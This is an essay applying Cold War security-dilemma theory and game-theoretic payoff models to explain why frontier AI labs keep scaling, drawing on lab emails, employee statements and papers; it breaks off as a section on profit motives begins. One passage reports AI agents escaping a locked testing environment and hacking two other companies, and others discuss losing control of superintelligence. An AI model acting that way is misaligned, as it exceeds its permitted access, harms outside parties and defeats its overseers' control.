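# Nuclear security dilemmas and why AI labs keep scaling

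## How fear of a first strike drives states to arm, and when they have enough

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to make itself safer make the other side less safe, so both arm although neither wants to attack. This is a common explanation of the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other might destroy its weapons in a surprise attack, so each kept building more. Observers often describe the handful of companies now competing to train increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the same terms. How well the nuclear account explains what these companies do, and whether they would slow down if they reached a "sufficient" margin of safety, depend largely on the details of that account, especially what it takes for a state to have enough weapons.

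### A dilemma without villains

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced it to groups living side by side with no authority above them, a condition he thought had existed in most periods of history. Such groups fear attack and domination, so they gather power to escape the power of others. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst too. Because no group can ever feel entirely safe, the cycle has no natural stopping point. Even two governments that want only to be left alone can drive each other to arm. Herz regarded the atomic stand-off of his own day as the extreme case.

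In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asks why the dilemma is much worse at some times than at others. He starts by contrasting states with private citizens, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet large enough to do that could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, though they tended to overlook how long German trade and colonies had been vulnerable to the British fleet.

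Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build a line too. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money on lines that cancelled each other out, but Britain would be no worse off than before. On balance, then, building was the better choice for Britain. Jervis points out that the memorandum omits the possibility that neither side would build.

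Even a government that is sincerely content with things as they are cannot bind its successors, so its neighbours have to plan for them too.

### The fear of a surprise attack

In a nuclear war, the most urgent targets are the other side's nuclear weapons. A first strike is a nuclear attack that aims to destroy those weapons before they can be used. A state's second-strike force is the part of its arsenal that would survive such an attack and could still retaliate. If a state keeps its bombers on a few open airfields, a rival might hope to destroy them in a first strike and avoid retaliation. The state knows this, so in a crisis it has a reason to use its bombers before it loses them.

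In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a US defence think tank, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether such a fear can feed on itself, so that two rational players become victims of nothing more than their expectations about each other. In his example, as Schelling (1980) gives it in the book *The Strategy of Conflict*, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would be glad to leave, and the householder would be glad to let him. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, and either thought is a reason to fire. Business partners who could each run off with the joint funds are in the same position.

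Schelling looked for a multiplying effect of fear, in which every round of "he thinks we think" adds a little to the chance of war, but did not find it in the first model he could solve. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0, so both sides prefer peace to everything else. He then gives each side a known probability of attacking anyway, whether from irrationality, from a hidden preference for war or because somebody launches by mistake.

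When the chance of an irrational attack is 0.2 on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 to a side if the other also means to hold back, while attacking is worth 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. When the chance is 0.8 on each side, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. If *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack, holding back is better as long as the chance of an irrational attack by the other side is below 1 − *h*, which is one half here. Mutual suspicion adds nothing to the original danger until the chance rises above that threshold, when war becomes certain.

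One unreliable side is enough to bring this about. Suppose one side has a 0.6 chance of attacking for no good reason and the other has only a 0.2 chance. The steadier side now does better to attack (0.2 against 0.12), the unreliable side knows this, and both go to war. The steadier side would end up better off if it lost the ability to achieve surprise. Attacking alone would then bring it 0 instead of 0.5, so holding back would again be its better choice (0.08 against 0).

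Schelling cared more about protecting weapons than about protecting people because weapons that can survive an attack reduce the incentive to strike first. In his Old West example, either man could kill the other with a pistol, which gave each a reason to draw first. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. A nuclear balance is stable in the same sense when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. Having equal numbers of weapons is neither necessary nor sufficient for this stability.

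### How many warheads are enough

Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, thought that most of his contemporaries misunderstood deterrence. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States sped up its bomber and missile programmes to match or surpass Soviet technology. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that this confused deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first. In his view, deterrence depended on the force that would survive an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if each bomber stood at a separate base in an extremely strong shelter, its chance of surviving an attack would be about one in a million.

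As a hypothetical example, suppose a government judges that it needs 100 surviving warheads to deter an attack. If 10% of its warheads would survive a first strike, it has to own 1,000. If the rival then adds missiles and the share that would survive drops to 5%, those 1,000 warheads would leave only 50. The government now has to own 2,000 to be as safe as it was before, even though its aims have not changed. But the rival sees 1,000 new warheads that could also hit its own missiles, finds that its own surviving share has dropped, and makes the same calculation.

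If the government instead puts its warheads on submarines that the rival cannot find, and 60% would survive whatever the rival builds, it needs about 167 warheads to have 100 survive (100 divided by 0.6). It would still need only 167 if the rival multiplied its arsenal by ten. Nuclear sufficiency means having enough surviving weapons to deter an attack, however many weapons the rival has. The government needs fewer warheads than before, but the more important change is that the number no longer depends on the rival's arsenal. If the survival rate stayed at 10% no matter what the rival did, the government would need 1,000 warheads, but it could still stop there.

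In his 1961 budget message, President Kennedy used "sufficient" in nearly this sense. He wanted any aggressor to understand that "sufficient retaliatory forces will be able to survive a first strike", penetrate the aggressor's defences and inflict unacceptable loss (U.S. Naval Institute, 1964).

Wohlstetter would have thought this calculation too simple, because survival is only one of the six hurdles he listed. A retaliatory force also has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive an order from someone still able to give it, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. If half of the surviving warheads failed at one of these later hurdles, and 100 had to arrive, the state with submarines would need about 333. A rival could raise that number by improving its defences, but not merely by adding missiles. In Air & Space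 Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter called a guaranteed second-strike capability neither automatic nor easy, and he directed the point about difficulty at people who thought a small force would be enough.

In the late 1950s, the US Navy argued that a limited nuclear force was enough to deter the Soviet Union. *How Much is Enough?* (Burr, 2009) collects declassified documents on this doctrine, known as "finite deterrence", which Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, promoted. The Navy would build a force able to destroy a limited list of Soviet cities and command centres. Burke thought about 40 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each, 640 missiles in all, would be reasonable, and he did not ask for the abolition of every bomber and land-based missile. Because the submarines could survive an attack, leaders would not have to launch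 in haste and would have "time to think in periods of tension", as Burke put it. In early 1960, Maurice Stans, President Eisenhower's budget director, heard that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, which was enough to destroy all of Russia. He asked why the country needed the other missiles, the bombers and the overseas bases, and by his account was told that this was someone else's problem.

The requirement of 100 warheads in the sum above is a judgement about what would frighten an enemy, and experts disagreed widely about it. A Navy report of 1957 in Burr's collection estimated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred, which suggests that even a small number would do great damage. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, questioned whether a threat to cities alone, with perhaps 10 million Russian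 dead, would be enough to deter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a comment on Wohlstetter's paper, adopted his premise that only the surviving force counts, and concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". This conclusion is understandable if planners are unsure how much of their force would survive. If they knew the survival rate, they could divide the requirement by it and stop there, but when they have to guess the rate and expect the rival to keep lowering it, they always have a reason to ask for more.

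Schelling also described an odd route to sufficiency, in which both sides build more missiles. Suppose an attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the one it aims at, and the defender needs 100 left over. Against 200 missiles the attacker needs slightly more than 200. Against 400 it needs more than 800, because it has to fire at each target twice, and against 800 it needs more than 2,400. The number of missiles the attacker needs grows faster than the defender's force. So when both sides have many missiles, neither needs to panic if it falls a little behind, and a small amount of cheating on an arms treaty would not matter much. Schelling thought the picture too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races. It also assumes that one missile can destroy at most one other. A missile that carries several warheads, each aimed at a different silo, can destroy several missiles, which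 gives the advantage back to whoever fires first.

### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis built a general theory from such differences between weapons. He argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether a state's defensive weapons differ visibly from those it would need to attack.

The balance between attack and defence determines how strongly each side in an arms race has to react to the other. If a state can offset each dollar of its rival's new offensive forces with 50 cents, and the rival can respond at the same rate, then $100 million of new spending leads to a response of $50 million, then $25 million, and total spending levels off at about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, the responses grow from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million, and keep growing. (These figures are illustrative;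 Jervis gives the reasoning in words.) Whether striking first with existing forces gives an advantage is a separate question. When it does, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

Jervis argues that nuclear weapons have the same effect as if defence had the upper hand, even though nobody can defend a city against them, because an attack makes no sense when the attacker will perish in turn. Both sides can have a second-strike force at the same time, and each can protect its own for much less than the other would have to spend to threaten it. He put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than 1% of its national product, most of it spent on redundant systems as insurance.

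Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones eases the security dilemma further. A land-based missile can retaliate against a city, but it can also start a war by destroying missiles in their silos, so a rival learns little about a state's intentions by counting its missiles. When Jervis wrote, submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and a state needs separate anti-submarine forces to hunt the other side's submarines. If both sides rely on missile submarines, each can build as many as it likes without threatening the other's, and "the crucial nexus in the arms race is severed". A state that does not want to strike first can show this by not building forces that can track the other side's submarines.

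Counterintuitively, this makes a weapon that can only kill civilians defensive, because nobody gains by using it first. A state that protects its people with city shelters and missile defences can threaten others freely, so those protections count as offensive. Schelling compared leaving each side's population exposed to the old practice of exchanging hostages.

A state has to study submarine detection even if it only wants to know whether its own submarines are safe, and its rival cannot easily tell why it is doing so. Schelling advised searching hard for a detection method while hoping that none existed. He even doubted that the United States should want to be the only side with invulnerable submarines, since an enemy that fears losing its weapons is more likely to use them.

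Jervis combined his two conditions into four possible worlds. The table gives his nuclear example of each.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence, or deterrence, has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: each side aims vulnerable missiles at the other's vulnerable missiles | A milder dilemma: both sides have well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each |
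| **Offensive and defensive weapons differ** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible: both sides rely on submarines, and the submarines are easy to hunt | Doubly stable: both sides rely on submarines that nobody can find |

Leaders' beliefs about their world can matter as much as the facts. Jervis thinks the European powers of 1914 could have lived in the safest of these worlds, since trenches and machine guns gave the defender an enormous advantage. But their leaders thought the attacker had the advantage, prepared to attack, and behaved much as if they were in the most dangerous world. Mistaken beliefs can also reduce the danger, and Jervis suspects the 1950s would have been more hazardous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers were.

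Sufficiency depends on belief in the same way, and Jervis considers two objections to it. The first is that other countries may read the number of missiles as a sign of will, so a state that doesn't match its rival looks as if it has given up, even though its submarines are safe. The second is that a rival with many more missiles might use a few at a time, wearing down the state's forces without provoking the final retaliation. Jervis replies that what governments say encourages both fears. If American spokesmen had consistently called anything beyond a secure second-strike force a waste of money, he doubts that allies or neutral countries would have judged the superpowers by their stockpiles. This is plausible, but it makes "enough" partly a matter of persuasion, and the superpowers were not persuaded they had enough even when each had thousands of warheads.

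### Racing out of fear and racing out of greed

So far, both sides have been states that would rather not compete. Jervis uses two games from game theory to distinguish such states from those that would race even if they were perfectly safe. In both games, each side chooses to hold back or to race. As an illustration, each side gets 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. The games differ only in what a side gets when it races alone.

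| Payoff to one side | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 (assurance game) or 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 2 |

Suppose racing alone is worth 3. Each side then prefers joint restraint, which is worth 4, and would race only if it doubted that the other would hold back. This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. A side that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back will therefore race, reluctantly and only out of fear.

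If racing while the rival holds back is worth 5 instead, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back for any probability between 0 and 1. Even a side that is certain its rival will hold back does better to race, by 5 to 4. Fear may also be present, since holding back against a racer still brings 0, but greed is enough to make a side race. Promises and inspections will not change the choice as long as the payoffs stay the same.

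In Jervis's view, how badly a side does if it holds back while its rival races is the main driver of the security dilemma. In the assurance game, if the payoff for that outcome rises from 0 to 1, a side needs only a one-half chance that its rival will hold back, down from two thirds, to do the same. If the payoff rises to 2, the side can hold back without trusting its rival at all. A secure second-strike force has this effect for a state that wants only to survive, because a rival's buildup then does little to threaten it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change still leaves a side that expects restraint tempted to race for the extra point.

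The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was largely about how much harm the US would suffer if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. Opponents of a crash programme, Jervis writes, thought the US margin of safety was large enough for the country to be secure even if the Soviets took the lead. The programme's advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. The two sides could have disagreed about the bomb even if they had agreed entirely about Soviet intentions.

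Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble a stag hunt when the same players meet repeatedly with no known end. Suppose each side can see what the other did and would respond to one betrayal by racing forever. A side that races first then gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while mutual restraint gives it 4 every round. With these payoffs, restraint wins if each side values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. That condition fails if one side could decide the contest by racing alone for a single round, because there may then be no later rounds.

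Two sides that are already racing look the same in either game. Each gets a payoff of 2 and says the other left it no choice, which is true in the assurance game. To tell which game they are in, an observer has to know what each side would do if it felt safe.

### Frontier labs and the word "margin"

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Scaling means raising a model's capability with more computing power, more data, better algorithms or more AI-assisted research. If fear drives the labs to scale, it is a fear of being outpaced, meaning that a lab expects a serious loss if a rival reaches a higher capability first.

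Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are already common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Scholars in this literature tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy rather than a particular weapon. Critics add that non-state actors, including private companies, do much of the development, and that AI is harder to detect than a missile. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because it gives people precise terms for strategic situations, and because it helps to learn that a nuclear solution would fail for AI. That seems right, provided that the terms keep their meaning when applied to AI. "Margin" is the term most likely to lose its meaning, since people use it for at least three things.

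In the nuclear case, a margin protects a state from a rival's attack. A state has sufficiency when enough of its weapons would survive to deter an attack, however many the rival has. In the calculation above, the state with 60% survival has enough at about 167 warheads, so with 200 it has about 33 more than it needs.

A lab's safety margin is the gap between the risk that its own model poses, after safeguards, and the risk that is acceptable. If a lab could show that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, and the acceptable figure were 1 in 1,000, it would have a safety margin. If the next model's risk were 1 in 100, it would have none. (Both the figures and the idea that anyone can measure them so neatly are for illustration.)

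A competitive lead is how far a lab is ahead of its nearest rival, measured in capability or in months. If the rival would need six more months of work to match the lab's best model, the lab has a six-month lead.

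## The case that labs scale up because they fear being outpaced

A lab with a six-month lead could stop scaling for six months and spend the time making its models safer. If fear drives the labs, the leading lab keeps scaling because it expects a serious loss if a rival gets ahead and it cannot make its rivals stop too. Each lab may prefer that everyone slow down, as in the assurance game, and still keep scaling because the others might not slow down.

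### What people at the labs say

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support international work on pacing. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast model capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The employees wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that going slower would provide much-needed time, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

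This is good evidence that the people who build the models feel pressure, but weaker evidence about what kind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, while Gao's comment sounds more like an assurance game. In either game, joint restraint beats a joint race, so a greedy company and a frightened one would both gain from an agreement that bound everybody. A signature is therefore compatible with both. The pressure could also be fear of losing revenue and investors, which is a different explanation.

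In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that one lab could pause immediately, but that "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. They also argued that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

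A player in an assurance game would behave this way. But Favaro and Clark also call the incentive to cheat on a pause "enormous", because whoever carried on "could inherit the lead". That temptation turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. They describe Anthropic, their own company, as willing to hold back and worry that somebody else would not be. A rival could describe itself as willing too and have the same worry about Anthropic.

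In 2023 Anthropic pledged to stop training a model if it could not guarantee proper safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. When the company dropped the pledge, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports.

### OpenAI's early fear of Google

The fear of being outpaced predates the current models, and it is part of the reason OpenAI was founded. Many of the founders' emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and through OpenAI's own posts. In May 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If so, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project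 for AI". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance". In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, was causing him "extreme mental stress".

OpenAI's founders kept raising their estimate of how much money they needed. In November 2015, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. In June 2017, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever reported in an email that researchers could now link hundreds of processors to run one large experiment quickly, so the smallest competitive cluster of computers was 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI (2024) published this email along with one from December 2018, in which Musk put OpenAI's chance of being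 relevant next to Google at 0% without a dramatic change and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately". Like the state with vulnerable missiles, OpenAI needed an amount that depended on what its rival had.

These emails are better evidence of fear than most public statements because they were not written for the public. But the two sides in a lawsuit helped choose which ones became public, and OpenAI published its selection to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. Musk also used the threat from DeepMind to give the staff a sense of urgency. Money was a motive too, since Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman admitted in September 2017 that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions.

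### How the labs fit the nuclear account

AI labs threaten each other less directly than the two Cold War governments, which aimed weapons at each other. Labs mostly fear that the wrong people will end up in control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In their September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman agreed with Musk that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but told Musk they had the same worry about him, because the company he proposed would give him a path to absolute control. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

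This kind of suspicion is now common. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that companies sometimes define themselves against each other, for example as the safer or the less ideological one.

On this view, the lab that comes second to AGI would lose its say over what happens next, much as a state that suffers a successful first strike loses its ability to retaliate. Musk predicted in January 2018 that "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness for the 2026 trial, spoke of a "winner-take-all" struggle over AI that itself threatens humanity, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

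Labs also can't be sure of each other's intentions. Jervis pointed out that a peaceful government cannot bind its successors, and Sutskever and Brockman made a similar argument about Musk. He had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, and they replied that he might choose to keep control once the company got close to it. A rival that had relied on Anthropic's 2023 pledge would have been disappointed. Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did, so even a cautious lab's safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do.

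Progress is also hard to check. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of a model's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Inspectors could look inside a lab, but they might see algorithms and training data that the lab has every reason to keep from competitors.

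The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Brundage, are less worried about secrecy. They expect major breakthroughs to be fairly visible because companies have strong commercial reasons to publicise them. That seems right for models on sale, which competitors can test, but it is less reassuring about models that labs keep to themselves. For example, when Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos had found serious security flaws in widely used software, it had not yet released the model.

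The last part of the nuclear account is that a defensive step can look like a bid for dominance. In July 2017, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed in order to build safe AGI, including an "overwhelming hardware advantage". One chip design would put OpenAI almost level with Google, and exclusive access to another would put it far ahead of everyone. Someone at Google who saw the list could not have told whether OpenAI was trying to catch up or to dominate.

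Restricting access to a model can cause the same alarm. In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic was using its top-ranked model for its own frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company might restrict a model this way because it worries about AI that improves itself, but Howard thought the effect was to advance the frontier and increase a dangerous imbalance of power. In Jervis's terms, the labs' offensive and defensive steps look alike, because a lab would buy chips and train larger models whether it wanted only to keep up or to dominate.

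### Why a small lead could become a large one

Labs have more reason to fear falling behind if a small lead can turn into a large one, and AI-assisted research is the main reason to think it could. A lab with a better model can use it to build the next model faster. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. Anthropic also regularly tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026.

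These figures overstate the effect on research as a whole, and Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity better than quality. But Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

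How this affects a lead depends on how one measures the lead. Suppose two labs double their capability every six months, and one is six months ahead. When the leader is at 2, the follower is at 1. Two years later, they are at 32 and 16. The gap in capability has grown from 1 to 16, but the follower is still six months behind.

Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the leader needs six months for the first, three for the second, six weeks for the third, and so on. The follower goes through the same steps six months later. After six months, the leader is at 2 and the follower is at 1. A little over five months after that, the leader has reached 16 and the follower has still not reached 2. The lead is still six months, but the leader is now more than eight times as capable as the follower, up from twice. If a model's power over its rivals depends on the gap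 in capability, being second or pausing has become far more dangerous.

(The numbers are only an illustration, and real capability has no such simple scale.)

The leader needs another advantage for its lead to also grow in months. It could keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one, or earn enough to buy more computers than its rival. The follower can also shorten the gap by, for example, copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its model. Brundage thinks frontier companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their work.

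Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did four fifths of the work instantly and people did the remaining fifth at their old speed, research would be only five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. A shortage of chips or electricity could have the same effect. So doubling times would have to keep shrinking for some time before a six-month lead became overwhelming, and nobody knows whether they will.

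### The race with China

Governments have armed forces, so they have more reason than companies to fear that a rival could overpower them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would decide the balance of military power, and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He concluded that the United States and its allies had to build it first.

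*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes what would have to be true for this argument to work. Superintelligence would have to arrive as a sudden leap, because if progress were gradual, other states could keep up, or see what was coming and interfere. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that could still retaliate could deter a rival that had superintelligence.

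Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and give an example. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If the US government regards those two outcomes as equally bad, it will build, because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China going ahead was only 5%, or if its own risk of losing control were 30%.

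Katzke and Futerman then argue that the assumptions in favour of racing also make a race extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to be at America's mercy has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. A sudden leap in capability leaves little time to work out how to control the system. And even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over their own country. Given these dangers, they think both states would prefer joint restraint, which makes the situation an assurance game (they call it a trust dilemma).

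In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, compared with two thirds in the earlier example. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

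I would put less weight on the exact payoffs than on what they assume about leaders' beliefs.

A government that expected to win safely might value racing alone at more than 10, which would put it in a prisoner's dilemma. The Lowy Institute describes a bleaker possibility, a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

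Other scholars doubt that AI would be so decisive. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI would not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. The defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone so close together that the first can't exploit its lead. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

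Lab leaders often cite this rivalry between states as their reason for not slowing down. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared AI chips to nuclear weapons, and Hassabis said that China was only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). As quoted in Stellar Moments, Amodei said he couldn't slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, only "competition between me and Demis" would remain, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

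The labs feared each other before they feared China, although Amodei's argument implies that most of their fear comes from rivalry between states. OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google, and in the published emails China comes up only in July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plans for AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". By then the founders had already decided they needed far more computing power. The labs' fear of each other would probably outlast a ban on chip sales. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination between companies in democracies were legally difficult and would need government support, so working things out with Hassabis may be harder than he suggested in Davos.

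### No lab can disarm another

If Google trains a better model, OpenAI's model still works as well as before, and the company's researchers can carry on with the next one. OpenAI therefore has no reason to rush to use its model before losing it, as a state that fears a nuclear first strike might with its weapons. States might sabotage or bomb each other's data centres, but companies can't do so openly and stay in business.

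The closest thing to a surprise attack in OpenAI's founding emails is a threat to hire away its staff. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on staff to kill the new lab. OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day, and the lab survived.

Companies can also survive in second place, and even recover from it. OpenAI was calling itself the leading AI research lab six years after Musk put its chances at 0%. Musk had qualified his estimate with "without a dramatic change", though, and OpenAI did go on to raise billions. Its history shows that a lab can catch up from far behind, but not what would have happened if OpenAI had stopped scaling.

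People who think the fear is justified have two main replies. One is that a lab that falls behind could permanently lose its influence over how AI turns out. The strong form of this argument, the "AGI dictatorship" of the emails, requires a decisive winner. If three labs reach AGI within a few months of each other, none can dictate to the others, and a lab that finishes two months behind the first has lost little. The weaker form is that governments and other companies may listen more to labs near the frontier, even if no lab wins decisively. In 2018, Brockman wanted OpenAI to give governments trusted advice and to keep other developers honest by "leading by example". But a lab could do that from second or third place, so this is a reason to stay near the front, not to fear every rival's next model.

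The other reply is that a rival's unsafe system could harm everyone. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The harm didn't depend on either company losing a race, so this fear is reasonable even if no lab can ever win decisively.

Fear of a reckless rival is a weaker argument for scaling, though. If a careful lab is six months ahead of a reckless one, the reckless lab's system still arrives six months later. The lead helps only if the careful lab does something useful with it. With a decisive advantage, it could stop its rival from finishing. Even without one, it could build defences and develop safety methods that the rival is willing to adopt. Meanwhile, its own progress may push the rival to hurry. The same fear can equally be a reason to slow down together, which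 is how Gao sees it. Brockman wrote in 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race.

So the fear that makes even a short delay intolerable depends on the race having a decisive winner, or at least on lab leaders believing it will. As with the generals of 1914, a mistaken belief could be enough to drive a race. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the US government has relatively little influence over what people believe about AGI. Companies have much more, and they have a strong incentive to describe AGI as world-changing because that attracts investment.

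## The case that labs scale up for gain and from momentum

Besides investment, a better model brings a lab customers, talented staff and prestige, and the lab would want most of these even if it had no rivals. Gain is therefore the main alternative to fear as an explanation of scaling. Momentum is a related explanation. Once a lab has bought computing power years ahead and hired people to build the next model, stopping is expensive, whatever made the lab start.

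### What a better model brings

Anthropic took in $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes these figures from the amended S-1 prospectus that the company filed ahead of its initial public offering. In the first half of the year, about 80% of revenue came from businesses that pay according to how much they use the models (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Anthropic therefore earns more from a customer when its models can do more of that customer's work. Demand for two products, Claude Code and Cowork, surprised Anthropic this year, and it scrambled to find enough computing power, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

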